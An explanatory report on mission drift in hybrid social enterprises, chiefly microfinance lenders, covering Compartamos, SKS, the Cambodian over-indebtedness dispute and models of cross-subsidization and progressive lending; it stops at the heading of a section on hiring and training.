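# Hybrid organizations with dual missions and the evidence on mission drift

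## What hybrid organizations are and what counts as mission drift

A hybrid organization combines logics, identities or forms that do not conventionally go together. The best-studied hybrids pursue a social mission, such as reducing poverty or bringing unemployed people back to work, and sell goods or services to pay for it. Supporters see them as a way to do good without relying on donors. Sceptics suspect that an organization that has to earn its own income will eventually put income ahead of its social mission, an outcome they call mission drift. Researchers have debated for about two decades how often this happens and what, if anything, prevents it.

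### Institutional logics

Suppose a woman who sells vegetables in a market borrows a hundred dollars and repays on time. A banker concludes that the lender has recovered its costs and can safely lend to her again, while a development worker takes the repayment as a sign that her household is better off. Both approve of the loan, but they disagree about the interest rate. The banker would charge as much as borrowers will pay, and the development worker objects to making large profits from poor people.

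Each of them judges by an institutional logic, a set of shared beliefs and practices from which people in a field learn which goals and means are proper. Kent and Dacin (2013), in *Bankers at the Gate*, trace how microfinance, or lending very small sums to poor people, grew out of both the banking and development logics and for a while met the standards of both. Bringing together people from the two fields was harder than combining the arguments. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor* reports that when commercial microfinance began, radical social workers found themselves in a bank and bankers found themselves holding meetings in a street market, which neither group had expected. Open University's *A story of changing the rules* describes how BancoSol, a Bolivian microfinance bank, wanted to avoid both the paternalism of charities and the coldness of bankers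 in how it treated its clients.

### The kinds of organization

Hybrid organizations such as cooperatives, hospitals and universities have mixed the rationales of different sectors for centuries, as *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals* (Battilana, 2018) notes. Definitions of the hybrid vary, but *Navigating Institutional Plurality* (Mair, Mayer and Lutz, 2015) finds that most scholars agree that hybrids involve many kinds of stakeholder, pursue several goals that often conflict, and engage in inconsistent activities. New hybrids have no "ready-to-wear" model for handling such tensions, according to *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010).

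A social enterprise is an organization with a social mission that earns much of its income by selling goods or services. Battilana distinguishes it from an ordinary company because its social mission ranks at least as high as profit, and from a charity because it earns its income commercially. "Much" is imprecise here. Mair and her co-authors surveyed 70 social enterprises in 2011, all affiliated with the Schwab Foundation, which supports established ones. Sales brought in 54 percent of their revenue on average, but the median was 45 percent, so at least half got most of their money from other sources. Not every social enterprise is a hybrid. Some run much like ordinary companies, charities or public bodies, as Battilana explained in an interview with Gibson (2013), in *Research finds rising numbers of 'hybrid organizations' across sectors*.

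A microfinance institution (MFI) makes small loans to people whom ordinary banks do not serve. The best known is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which the economist Muhammad Yunus formally established in 1983. Early MFIs mostly lent to small groups whose members had chosen one another. If one member failed to repay, the whole group lost access to credit, so social ties replaced the collateral an ordinary bank would require. By 2007, the Microcredit Summit Campaign reported 3,350 MFIs with 154.8 million clients (cited in Kent and Dacin).

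A work integration social enterprise (WISE) is a business that employs long-term unemployed people to help them return to the job market. Hot Bread Kitchen, a New York bakery, is a WISE or closely resembles one. *In Search of the Hybrid Ideal* (Battilana, Lee and colleagues, 2012) describes how the bakery's employees, mostly immigrant women on low incomes, bake the breads of their home countries and learn skills that can lead to management jobs in the food industry.

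MFIs and WISEs can drift in different ways because an MFI exists to help its customers, while a WISE such as a bakery exists to help the workers it trains. An MFI could drift by charging its borrowers more or by seeking wealthier ones, the two possibilities that Battilana and colleagues name. A WISE could drift without changing its customers or prices if it stopped hiring the people who are hardest to train.

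Some hybrids keep their social and commercial activities further apart. Mobile School, a Belgian nonprofit, brings teaching materials to street children, who cannot pay, and its founder set up a consulting business called Streetwize to fund it. He saw a risk that the two organizations would become disconnected. In *The governance of social enterprises*, Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014) distinguish differentiated hybrids like this one from integrated hybrids, in which the same activity serves both goals.

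### How common hybrids are

The most cited figures come from Echoing Green, an American nonprofit that gives fellowships to people starting social ventures. Battilana and colleagues reviewed more than 3,500 applications and reported that 37 percent relied on hybrid models in 2006 and almost 50 percent in 2010 and 2011. They describe these as ventures that combined earned and donated income, but the breakdown Battilana gave to Gibson shows that the count is slightly broader.

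| Planned source of income | 2006 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Donations only | 63.2% | 54.2% |
| Donations and earned income | 33.0% | 40.6% |
| Earned income only | 3.9% | 5.2% |

The 37 percent therefore includes applicants who planned to take no donations at all. On the strict count, the share rose from 33 to about 41 percent, still a real shift in five years. But these were the plans of people applying to one fellowship, and some of the growth followed the financial crisis of 2007–08, when founders had new reasons not to rely on donors. The figures are weak evidence of how many hybrids are operating, and they stop in 2011. A census would be hard to carry out because, as Mair and colleagues note, no legal marker identifies a social enterprise.

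### What mission drift means

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organization's actual priorities away from its stated mission. In this literature the shift is usually toward commercial goals, but an organization can also drift from its financial goal, as a microfinance institution would if it kept forgiving loans until it could no longer lend.

In *Anchors Aweigh*, Grimes, Williams and Zhao (2019) define drift differently, as a gap that outsiders perceive between an organization's actions and its image. They classify these actions as coordinated if leaders design and oversee them, or uncoordinated if members act independently. They also classify them as core if they change what the organization offers or whom it serves, or peripheral if they change only supporting matters such as administration. Coordination makes a departure look intended, and so less like a betrayal. Observers saw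 Google's moves into robotics and biotechnology as planned extensions of the company, whereas General Motors let its brands' price ranges overlap and ended up with cars that seemed inconsistent with their names. Core changes make an organization look responsive, as when Netflix began to produce its own programmes. On this account, drift can benefit an organization if its leaders manage it well.

They also predict that organizations with very little spare money and those with a great deal of it will depart from their core business more often than those in between, because those with little follow whoever funds them and those with a lot indulge pet projects. The paper is conceptual and illustrates its propositions with company stories but does not test them.

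Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, object that the theory assumes each organization has one clear mission, which hybrids lack. When separate units pursue separate missions, one audience may welcome a change that another regards as drift. If the missions are integrated, observers may have no fixed standard for judging a change. For example, a nanotechnology start-up that does more basic science could be neglecting its products or investing in them. They also doubt that audiences judge a change less harshly when it is visibly intentional, since people tend to forgive accidents more readily than deliberate departures.

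Another reason not to define drift by perception is that organizations can influence how they are perceived. Grimes and colleagues themselves list ways organizations repair their image: playing a change down, justifying it, or describing the mission so broadly that the new activity fits. If drift is only what outsiders perceive, a microfinance institution could end its drift with a good publicity campaign, without changing its lending.

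### What mission drift is not

An openly decided change of mission is not drift. Past work treated drift as slow, unintended and often visible only in retrospect, and Varendh-Mansson and colleagues complain that the concept stops being useful once it also covers strategy. The distinction can become less clear over time. Google had been entering new markets for years before its co-founder Larry Page suggested that it had outgrown its mission statement, and it later reorganized as Alphabet. Such an announcement establishes the mission from then on but leaves open whether the organization had already departed from the old one.

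A change of methods is not mission drift. If it were, microfinance would have counted as drift from the start, because its founders used banking methods to fight poverty. Most disputes about drift begin with disagreement on this point. Devex's *What's the real deal on for-profit microfinance* reports an opinion piece in which Yunus treated commercialization as a sign of mission drift. The founders of Compartamos, a Mexican nonprofit lender that became a bank and sold shares to the public, defended commercialization as a better way to reach the same end. Deciding between these views requires looking at whom the lender serves after it commercializes, and on what terms, rather than at its legal form.

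A hybrid organization can fail without mission drift. Battilana told Gibson that hybrids fail if they lose sight of the social mission or if they cannot earn enough to keep going. Only the loss of the social mission is drift in the usual sense. A microfinance institution that goes bankrupt while lending to the very poorest has failed its clients, but its priorities may not have changed.

Growth can also lower an MFI's share of poor clients. If an MFI with 10,000 poor clients adds 5,000 better-off ones and keeps everyone it had, the share falls from 100 to 67 percent and any average across clients shifts with it, yet no poor person has lost a loan. This growth becomes drift if the lender starts turning poor applicants away, or if every new dollar goes to better-off clients while poor people are still applying. Researchers can't tell from a falling share alone whether growth has become drift.

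### What a claim of drift has to show

A claim of drift needs a stated mission, and it should be the one in force at the start of the period, because organizations rewrite their missions. Facebook's leaders replaced "more open and connected" with a new statement after heavy public criticism, and anyone who judged the company's earlier conduct by the later wording could miss a departure from the original. The organization must also have held the mission sincerely, since it cannot drift from a goal it never had. Mair and colleagues found social enterprises that identified strongly with one logic and governed themselves by its rules, and they speculate that some of these are hybrids for symbolic reasons.

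A claim of mission drift also needs a measure of the same organization's priorities at several dates, such as whom it serves, whom it hires and where it spends. Figures for a whole field are not enough. Kent and Dacin cite a 1995 World Bank survey in which commercial banks made up 7.8 percent of microfinance organizations and held 78 percent of outstanding loans, while non-governmental organizations made up 73 percent and held 4 percent. These figures would look the same if every charity had stayed faithful to its mission and a few large banks had entered the field. Good measures for single organizations are scarce because social results are hard to observe, so researchers often use indirect measures such as average loan size.

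Finally, researchers have to rule out other causes. Suppose an MFI becomes a bank and five years later its clients are richer. The bank may have pursued richer clients, but it's also possible that its existing clients prospered, that the whole country did, or that the bank opened branches in a city. Comparing the bank with similar lenders that did not convert helps a good deal, though not completely, because lenders that choose to convert may already have been moving upmarket.

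### The competing views

Scholars who expect commercial goals to displace social ones usually point to funding. *A Model of Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (2008) begins with donors who share a microfinance institution's (MFI's) aim of reducing poverty, then adds a funder who wants profit. Lending to the poorest earns less, so the MFI comes under pressure to make larger loans. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* also attributes drift to heavy dependence on one provider of resources, as well as to the demands of competing institutional environments. In *What Win-Win Lost*, Morduch and Ogden (2024) argue that microfinance as a whole has not become fully commercial and has settled on interest rates high enough to attract governments, foundations and social investors but too low to cover all its costs.

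Others think that much apparent drift isn't drift, because a lender can make larger loans and still pursue its original mission.

The remaining views treat mission drift as a serious but preventable danger, though they disagree about how to prevent it. Battilana and Dorado recommend hiring and socializing people so that they come to share one identity. Other scholars emphasize the choice of practices from each logic, the founders' early emphasis on the social mission, or leaders who can attend to both missions without expecting the tension between them to go away.

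## The view that commercial goals win in the end

People who expect mission drift argue that nearly all the pressures on a social enterprise push it toward commercial goals, so it can drift even if nobody in it wants it to. Few of them think that managers choose drift.

### Why the pressures add up

When commercial and social goals compete for a manager's attention, the commercial problem is usually more urgent because an organization needs money every month. A microfinance institution that can't pay its loan officers is in trouble within weeks, whereas one that has stopped reaching the poorest villages may carry on for years before outsiders notice, and its accounts will probably look better in the meantime.

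Investors also have more leverage than poor clients. They can sell their shares or refuse to renew a loan, and managers will try to keep them from doing so. A poor client can't make a comparable threat, especially if the lender was losing money on her. Schmied (2014), in *Financial Performance and Social Goals of Microfinance Institutions*, argues that a microfinance institution with socially minded funders will attend to social goals to keep their support, while a profit-seeking investor will most likely ignore those goals. Growth tends to change who the funders are, because donations rarely grow as fast as a successful lender does.

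Growth also changes the staff. A lender with half a million borrowers needs people who understand audits and banking regulation, and it will hire most of them from banks. They may care a good deal about poverty, but they learned in their earlier jobs to focus on financial results.

Competition can also push a hybrid organization toward commercial goals. Suppose a lender uses its profit on better-off clients to subsidize loans to poor clients, and a rival arrives that serves only the better-off. The rival has no losses to cover, so it can charge less. The first lender must either match the lower price or lose better-off clients, and either way it has less money for loans to poor clients. This pressure is probably the hardest to resist, because it affects even an organization whose managers, staff and investors all remain loyal to the mission.

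Hybrids can resist each of these pressures. Donors can withdraw too, and a lender in a remote district may have no rivals. But even a small pressure would be enough for the argument to hold if it acted in the same direction for twenty years. This makes the argument hard to test, because it predicts the direction of drift but not the speed, and its supporters can always say that a hybrid that has kept its mission hasn't drifted yet.

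### The arithmetic of small loans

In microfinance, the pressure begins with the cost of a single loan. An officer has to visit the client, do the paperwork and collect the payments, which takes about as long for a small loan as for a large one. Suppose each loan costs 30 to make, and the lender earns a margin of 25 percent on the amount lent. The profit on a loan of size L is then 0.25L − 30, and the lender breaks even on a loan of 120. The last column below shows the result for a lender with 40,000 to lend.

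| Loan size | Margin earned | Cost | Profit per loan | Profit on 40,000 lent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 30 | −5 | −2,000 |
| 120 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 4,000 |
| 400 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 7,000 |

A lender that follows profit will move down this table without deciding to abandon anyone. It might offer reliable clients a larger second loan, leave a post vacant in a remote branch, and give its officers a target for the total amount lent. Together, these ordinary business decisions raise the average loan size and leave less time for new, poorer applicants. The fixed cost of 30 may also make the small loans look more profitable than they are. Schmied reports the economist Jonathan Conning's hypothesis that monitoring becomes more expensive as lenders try to reach poorer people, though Conning had only descriptive data to support it.

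The lender could instead charge more. It would need a margin of 30 percent to break even on a loan of 100 and 60 percent on a loan of 50, so the poorest borrowers would pay the highest rates. A legal limit on interest would prevent this, but it would also make small loans less attractive to the lender. If the margin fell from 25 to 15 percent, the smallest loan that breaks even would rise from 120 to 200.

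The lender could also accept the losses on small loans. The profit on one loan of 400 covers the losses on fourteen loans of 100, so the lender doesn't have to stop serving the poor. But someone has to defend those losses in every budget, and those who expect mission drift predict that people will eventually stop doing so.

### Compartamos

Banco Compartamos, a Mexican lender, is the case that divided the field. It began as a nonprofit in 1990 with grants from donors, among them CGAP, a partnership of development funders that includes the World Bank. It became a finance company in 2000 and a bank in 2006. In April 2007 its owners sold 30 percent of the shares to the public. Investors asked for 13 times the shares on offer, and the price rose 22 percent on the first day, according to CGAP (2007). The sale raised $450 million and left the bank worth more than $1.8 billion, as Salmon (2007)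 reports in *Outsize Returns From Investing in Microfinance*.

The original owners had paid about $6 million for their shares between 1998 and 2000. Directors and managers held 23.7 percent of the bank just before the sale, a stake worth more than $400 million at the new price.

Critics objected that this money came from borrowers. Salmon puts Compartamos's interest rates at more than 100 percent a year and its return on equity at more than 50 percent, and he reads CGAP's own study as an admission that investors gained at the borrowers' expense. Yunus of the Grameen Bank, among the harshest critics, said that microcredit was meant to free poor people from moneylenders and that lenders like Compartamos were becoming moneylenders themselves.

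*Poor people, rich returns* (The Economist, 2008) summarizes the argument of Compartamos's defenders that the profit motive could lift far more people out of poverty than charity could. The bank's client numbers rose by 46 percent a year between 2001 and 2006, according to FutureLearn, and it had 616,000 borrowers by the end of 2006. CGAP expected the sale to make microfinance more credible to commercial investors and so bring in private capital. Private individuals owned only a minority of the bank. CGAP lists the founding nonprofit with 39.2 percent of the shares, a fund of the American nonprofit Accion with 18.1 percent, and the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private investment, with 10.6 percent.

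The defence works better for the bank's earlier growth than for the sale itself. *Oferta Pública Inicial de Banco Compartamos* (2007) describes a secondary offering, in which existing owners sell their shares. The proceeds went to those owners, so the sale gave Compartamos no new money to lend. It may have drawn capital to other lenders, but that claim needs separate evidence.

The timing also weakens the critics' case. Investors wanted the shares because the bank was already extremely profitable, so the sale can't have caused the high interest rates, although it made the profits from them more visible. A better test of drift is whether the clients changed. FutureLearn also reports that total lending grew by 60 percent a year between 2001 and 2006, faster than client numbers. The amount owed per client must therefore have risen by almost 10 percent a year, or by more than half in five years,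 before adjusting for inflation. This could mean that the bank was moving toward richer clients, or that existing clients were borrowing more as their businesses grew. At the end of 2006, the average client still owed only about $440.

### SKS and the crisis in Andhra Pradesh

SKS, India's largest microlender, also began as a nonprofit. It sold shares to the public on 28 July 2010, when it had 5.8 million active borrowers. *Indian Microfinance Goes Public*, by Chen, Rasmussen and colleagues, reports that the offering valued the company at 40 times its annual earnings. At that price an investor earns 2.5 percent a year unless profits rise, so the shares made sense mainly to people who expected rapid growth. SKS aimed to reach 15 million clients by 2012, up from 6.8 million in March 2010, according to a press article reposted as Karmayog's *Microfight*. Five weeks after trading began, the share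 price had risen 42 percent.

Royston Braganza, the chief executive of Grameen Capital India, complained that lenders talked about their valuations while nobody asked whether they were lifting people out of poverty. Another critic quoted in Karmayog's *Profiting from poverty?* accused them of lending for televisions and dowries just to enlarge their loan books. Yunus argued in a New York Times opinion piece in January 2011 that having to satisfy shareholders led lenders to raise their interest rates and become aggressive in selling and collecting loans.

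Defenders pointed to how many people microfinance had yet to reach. CGAP's *IPO Represents a Critical Transition for Microfinance* puts the number of microfinance clients at 100 to 150 million and the number of people without access to formal finance at 2.7 billion. Donors were unlikely to fill that gap.

In October 2010, less than three months after the listing, the government of Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India, issued an ordinance that stopped most microlending there. Many borrowers had taken loans from several lenders at once and could not repay them, and there were numerous reports of debtors killing themselves. According to some reports, loan agents kidnapped children or pressed clients to kill themselves so that insurance would repay the debt.

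The listing came too late to have caused these debts. The Center for Global Development's *Will the Next Microcredit Implosion Happen in Chiapas?* (2013) notes that Daniel Rozas, a microfinance analyst, had already asked in November 2009 whether southern India had a microcredit bubble. Critics could more defensibly argue that the prospect of a listing may have encouraged SKS to grow fast beforehand. But several lenders were competing for the same households, so a borrower whom SKS turned away could have gone to another lender.

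The crisis in Andhra Pradesh also complicates the claim that social failure threatens an organization slowly or never. The threat came late, but then the state government's intervention hit the whole industry at once. Every lender had a commercial reason to prevent this, but a lender that limited its lending alone would have lost business immediately and shared the benefit with rivals that didn't.

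### Over-indebtedness in Cambodia

By 2013, Rozas was worried about Cambodia too. In *Is the World Bank to Blame for the Cambodian Microfinance Crisis?* (2026), he describes an industry meeting in July 2016 at which analysts, including International Monetary Fund economists, told lenders and investors that growth had to slow. The same month, the IFC arranged a $90 million loan for PRASAC, the largest and fastest-growing of the country's leading MFIs.

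The fullest account of what followed is *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC’s Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025), by the IFC's own watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). It traces how microfinance charities of the 1990s became commercial lenders, six of which are now among Cambodia's ten largest banking institutions. The average loan rose from $409 in 2006, or 67 percent of annual output per person, to $4,578 in 2023, or 188 percent. CAO cautions that the later figure may include some loans to larger businesses.

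In Cambodia, larger loans were not simply a sign of richer clients. Between 2016 and 2019 the number of clients grew by about 3 percent a year and total lending by about 24 percent, so nearly all the growth came from larger debts per client. CAO thinks some of this growth came from people taking new loans to repay old ones. The World's *World Bank rejects its own watchdog's findings* (2026) describes a farming family with an income of about $750 a year that had borrowed some $37,000 from four lenders. These lenders still served poor people, so if they drifted from their mission, they did so by lending on terms that could ruin their clients rather than by moving to better-off ones.

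Land collateral helps explain why a lender would take the risk. Cambodian MFIs came to rely on it, and a lender that can recover its money by having a borrower's field sold has less reason to check whether the harvest will cover the payments. Its repayment figures can look healthy while its clients lose their farms. The government's 18 percent interest cap, introduced in 2017, may have pushed lenders further toward larger loans by making small ones less profitable, although loans had already been growing much faster than incomes.

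CAO investigated a complaint by 18 borrowers. Fifteen said their livelihoods had suffered after they sold land or other assets to repay debts, ten had taken children out of school to help with repayment, and all but one reported threats from lenders' staff. CAO concluded that these harms were related to the IFC's failure to follow its social and environmental policy. It did not claim to evaluate Cambodian microfinance as a whole, and it credited the industry with benefiting many households.

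The IFC rejected the conclusion. Its *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026) calls the harms serious but attributes them to wider gaps in consumer protection and to borrowing from many lenders, some unconnected to the IFC. It also argues that lending and debt collection fall outside the policy in question. The board agreed with management in June 2026, finding "no policy noncompliance" and noting that the IFC's Cambodian clients had reached 1.7 million farmers. It approved a plan to help the 18 complainants with measures such as loan restructuring. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026) objects that the plan includes no compensation, debt relief or return of land.

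The World reports that the IFC had never before rejected the findings of its watchdog, CAO, and that CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, resigned in response. By early November 2026, only two families had accepted the IFC's help. Others said they no longer trusted it to be fair.

The change in the lenders' ownership matters more to the argument about drift than the dispute over policy does. CAO reports that international funders held 87 percent of the shares in the fifteen largest Cambodian MFIs in 2012 and had sold nearly all of their holdings to commercial investors by 2023. The Cambodia Daily's *Western Investors Are Losing the Ability to Shape the Future* describes Western investors who worried about over-indebtedness but were losing their influence over the lenders. Selling for that reason may ease an investor's conscience, but it leaves the lender with one fewer owner who cares about the problem.

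### Collapse instead of drift

Commercial pressure sometimes puts an organization out of business without changing its priorities. Tracey, Phillips and Jarvis (2011), in *Bridging Institutional Entrepreneurship and the Creation of New Organizational Forms*, studied Aspire, a British company that employed homeless people to sell goods from a catalogue door to door. Aspire won admirers and expanded to other cities through franchises, but it could not earn enough to support the jobs it had created. It could have drifted from its mission by hiring people who were easier to employ, but it kept employing homeless people until it collapsed.

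Aspire is a counterexample to the claim that every hybrid under financial pressure drifts, and the lending cases are counterexamples to the claim that charitable origins protect an organization's clients. These cases don't show how often hybrids drift. Compartamos and SKS became famous because of their spectacular share sales, and a small lender that served the same villages for thirty years would have attracted no such attention. The lending cases also come from an industry in which the poorest customers tend to be the least profitable, which need not be true for a bakery that trains its workers. None of them includes a comparison with similar lenders in the same market that stayed nonprofit, so they can't be used to separate the effect of commercial ownership from that of rapid growth or weak regulation.

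Failures like Aspire's also complicate studies that look only at hybrids still operating. If hybrids that refuse to compromise go bankrupt more often, the survivors will be more commercial on average than the original group, even if no organization changed its priorities.

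## The view that larger loans often serve the original mission

Between 2001 and 2006, the average Compartamos client's debt to the bank rose by almost 10 percent a year. Critics of commercial microfinance see such a rise as a sign that a lender is leaving the poor for richer clients. *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (Armendáriz and Szafarz, 2011) argues that a lender still committed to the poor may also make larger loans. It may offer clients larger loans after they have repaid earlier ones (progressive lending), or use the profit from larger loans to fund smaller, loss-making ones (cross-subsidization). The paper uses the term mission drift only when neither practice explains the rise and the lender replaces poor clients with better-off ones because they are profitable.

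### Progressive lending

A lender knows little about a new client, so it starts her on a small loan. If she repays, it learns that she can handle more, and the prospect of a larger loan gives her a reason to keep paying on time. Her business may also grow in the meantime.

In *BancoSol*, Gonzalez-Vega, Schreiner and colleagues (1996) tried to work out why loans grew at the Bolivian bank, where the average balance rose from $250 in 1992 to $542 in 1994. They reasoned that loans grow because clients prosper, because the lender learns what its clients can repay, or because it changes its policy, for instance by looking for wealthier people. Only a change of policy would suggest drift.

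In their survey of 259 borrowers, the average second loan was 70 percent larger than the first, the third 58 percent larger than the second, and the fourth 41 percent larger than the third. The increases then slowed to 22 percent for the fifth loan and 5 percent for the sixth. This is roughly what one would expect of a lender gradually learning how much its clients can repay. The average first loan was $142 and the average sixth loan $691, so BancoSol's average loan size would have risen as its clients gained experience even if it had recruited the same kind of people every year.

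The bank's policy did change for a while. First loans rose from $96 in 1991 to $170 in 1994, then fell back to $108 in 1995, when BancoSol became more cautious because arrears were growing. Gonzalez-Vega and colleagues conclude that most of the growth came from experience and client demand, and that BancoSol had not drifted. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on assumptions they could not test, since nobody can directly observe how much a client can repay. Clients who reach a sixth loan have also kept repaying and chosen to stay, so some of the increase may come from weaker borrowers dropping out.

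The verdict also covers only the bank's early years. The average loan later reached $3,500, according to BancoSol's head, Kurt Koenigsfest, in Triodos Investment Management's *History of BancoSol*. He says this is partly due to lending to small and medium-sized businesses. It's hard to attribute an average that high to market traders gradually moving up from $100 loans. Someone who thinks the larger loans serve the mission would probably have to argue that the business loans help to pay for the small ones.

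### Cross-subsidization

In the earlier example, the profit of 70 on one loan of 400 covers the losses of 5 each on fourteen loans of 100. Adding the large loan raises the average loan size from 100 to 120, because the lender now has 1,800 out in 15 loans. The lender has turned away no poor clients, and it can now afford to keep all fourteen.

Suppose another lender drops its fourteen poor clients and lends 120 each to fifteen somewhat better-off shopkeepers. A progressive lender, meanwhile, has fifteen poor clients who all started with loans of 100, repaid them and moved up to 120.

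| What the lender did | Loans | Total lent | Average loan | Profit | Clients who were poor when they joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added one better-off client | 14 of 100, 1 of 400 | 1,800 | 120 | 0 | 14 |
| Replaced its poor clients | 15 of 120 | 1,800 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Raised its poor clients' loans | 15 of 120 | 1,800 | 120 | 0 | 15 |

All three lenders break even, because each earns 25 percent on the same total and pays 30 per loan on the same number of loans. A donor who saw only the accounts and the average loan size could not tell them apart. With a list of every loan, the donor could identify the cross-subsidizing lender, but still could not tell which of the other two had abandoned its poor clients and which had helped them borrow more.

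### When a lender committed to the poor would still drift

Armendáriz and Szafarz modeled when a lender that wants to reach poor people would end up serving richer ones. In the simplest version, the lender has a fixed amount of capital, K, and makes N loans of size s, each of which costs γ to arrange, so that K = (s + γ)N. The lender wants as many clients as possible, so it keeps each loan as small as it can to leave more money for others. A higher γ reduces the number of loans but doesn't make them larger.

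They conclude that the cost of making loans doesn't cause drift by itself. But this version of the model leaves out interest, the reason larger loans are attractive in the critics' calculations.

The fuller version has poor clients, marked 1, and better-off clients without access to a bank, marked 2. The lender chooses the loan sizes s₁ and s₂ to maximize

N₁ + δN₂

subject to

K = (s₁ + γ₁)N₁ + (s₂ + γ₂)N₂, with s₂ ≥ s.

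N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of clients of each type, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the costs of serving one client of each type, excluding the loan itself. Poor clients cost at least as much to serve as better-off ones, since they may need more monitoring and training. The symbol s is now the smallest loan that a better-off client could use to start a project. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a better-off client counts toward the lender's goal. At 0 only poor clients count, and at 1 both types count equally.

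The lender again keeps poor clients' loans tiny, so each poor client costs it about γ₁ and each better-off client costs γ₂ + s. Leaving ties aside, there are three outcomes:

- If γ₂ + s is greater than δγ₁, the lender serves only poor clients.
- If γ₂ + s is positive but less than δγ₁, it serves only better-off clients, which Armendáriz and Szafarz call full mission drift.
- If γ₂ + s is negative, better-off clients bring in more than they cost, and the lender serves both types. This is cross-subsidization.

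A loan's net cost can be negative because the lender subtracts what it expects to earn from repayments. The loan of 400 in the example above has a net cost of −70.

Suppose a lender has K = 9,000 to spend, a poor client costs 30 and a better-off client costs 18. The lender can reach 300 poor people or 500 better-off ones. If it values a better-off client half as much as a poor one, the 500 count as 250 poor clients, so it lends to the poor. In a thinly populated region where a poor client costs 45, it could reach 200 poor people, so with the same values it would switch to the 500 better-off clients. Where poor people live close together and cost 15 each, it could reach 600 of them and would lend to them even if it valued both types equally.

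Armendáriz and Szafarz suspect this explains much of the contrast between South Asia, with about 31 percent of the world's poor, and Latin America, with about 8 percent. Poor clients should be cheaper to reach in South Asia. Latin America has more people who are better off but have no bank, so lenders there have more scope to cross-subsidize. They leave this conjecture for others to test.

In this model, a lender that values only poor clients never has a reason to abandon them. A lender drifts only if it also values reaching better-off people. Many lenders probably do. Bank Rakyat Indonesia, for example, describes its main mission as wide financial services for small entrepreneurs, a group that includes many people who aren't poor. The model also contradicts its creators' claim that cost differences alone can't produce drift. If a lender values both types of client equally, a large enough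 difference in cost leads it to lend only to the better-off.

The model describes a single moment, so it can produce drift over time only if something in it changes. The cost of reaching poor clients is likely to rise, because a growing lender uses up the easy locations first. BancoSol's operating cost per outstanding loan rose from $103 in 1992 to $135 in 1994, as it opened branches in places with less business. A lender in that position could cross the model's threshold without a change in anyone's values or any pressure from investors or donors. Other economists give funders a larger role. In a model by Biancini, Ettinger and Venet (2021), the incentives that funders must offer lenders create a trade-off between project quality and lending to poorer people.

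### What average loan size leaves out

Researchers use average loan size to measure depth of outreach, or how poor a lender's clients are, because most lenders report it. Kar (2013), in *Double Bottom-lines in Microfinance*, calls it very crude unless it is adjusted for national income. Among the ten largest microfinance institutions, Armendáriz and Szafarz found four whose main stated mission was reducing poverty. Their loans averaged about $175 in 2007, against $1,065 for the other six, but relative to income per head the averages were much closer, at 25 and 35 percent in 2006. In dollars, the loans of Mexico's Compartamos look large beside those of most Asian lenders, but e-MFP's *Microfinance in Mexico* reports that relative to income per head, Mexico's microloans are the smallest of any country's and India's are nearly three times as large.

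A small average loan also reveals little about a lender's aims. In 2007, the average was $188 at BRAC, a Bangladeshi organization that fights poverty, illiteracy and disease, and $199 at Spandana, an Indian company that aimed to be a leading provider of financial services.

Lenders also know that donors watch average loan size. D'Espallier, Hudon and Szafarz (2016), in *Aid Volatility and Social Performance in Microfinance*, found that lenders with less predictable subsidies charged higher interest rates but made slightly smaller loans. They suspect that lenders keep loans small to show commitment to their mission and raise interest rates instead, because donors watch those less closely. If so, a lender can treat its poor clients worse without this showing in its average loan size.

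### Objections to the defence

A lender can use this defence to excuse almost any increase in loan size. It can describe larger loans to long-standing clients as progressive lending, and loans to new, richer clients as a way to subsidize the poor. *Subsidy Uncertainty and Microfinance Mission Drift*, by Armendariz de Aghion, D'Espallier and colleagues, describes lenders that fear losing their subsidies and lend to wealthier clients to build reserves. The paper classes this as drift, but a manager could reply that it is delayed cross-subsidization, since the reserves will later pay for loans to poor people.

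A lender that justifies large loans as support for small ones should put the profit into small loans. Ten loans of 400 earn 700, enough to cover the losses on 140 loans of 100. If the lender still makes only fourteen small loans, it needs just 70 to cover their losses. One large loan earns that much, so the other nine need some other justification. Compartamos could hardly have used this defence, because its return on equity was more than 50 percent even after any losses on small loans. Progressive lending could still explain the growth of its loans.

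Even honest cross-subsidization changes whom managers worry about. In the first row of the table, one client out of fifteen accounts for 22 percent of the money lent and provides the only profit. If she asks for a lower rate or a quicker decision, the manager has good reason to agree, because losing her would put the other fourteen loans at risk. When a poor client leaves, the lender saves 5. Over the years, managers may come to design branches, products and staff bonuses around the clients who bring in the profit, even if nobody intends it. Hishigsuren (2007), in *Evaluating Mission Drift in Microfinance*, studied an Indian lender to poor rural women and traced drift to the strains of rapid growth rather than to any decision by its managers or board. At times the managers were unaware that social results were changing. A manager's belief that the large loans support the small ones is therefore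 weak evidence that they do.

Progressive lending has its own weakness, because a larger loan to the same person isn't always a sign of progress. In Cambodia, some clients probably took new loans to repay old ones. BancoSol's arrears grew after it raised its loan sizes, and it had to make its loans smaller again.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The size of first loans is the most useful figure to consider alongside the average. In the table above, the progressive lender still starts clients at 100, while the lender that replaced its poor clients starts them at 120. But first loans can also grow because a lender has become more confident about the same kind of client. Gonzalez-Vega and colleagues give the example of a lender that, as it gains experience, raises the first loan from $150 to $200 for someone able to repay $450.

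To rule out a shift toward richer clients, researchers need to know how poor clients are when they join. A short survey of housing and possessions at the first loan would be enough, if the lender repeats it with each year's new clients. Surveying all current clients instead would make a lender whose clients had prospered look as if it had recruited richer people.

The full distribution of loan sizes would show whether the lender still makes small loans alongside large ones, and profit by loan size would show whether the large loans subsidize the small ones. Researchers would also need to know how many poor applicants the lender turned away. That number would be the most direct evidence of whether better-off clients are crowding out poor ones, but a lender has little reason to publish it.

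## The view that hiring and training hold a mission in place

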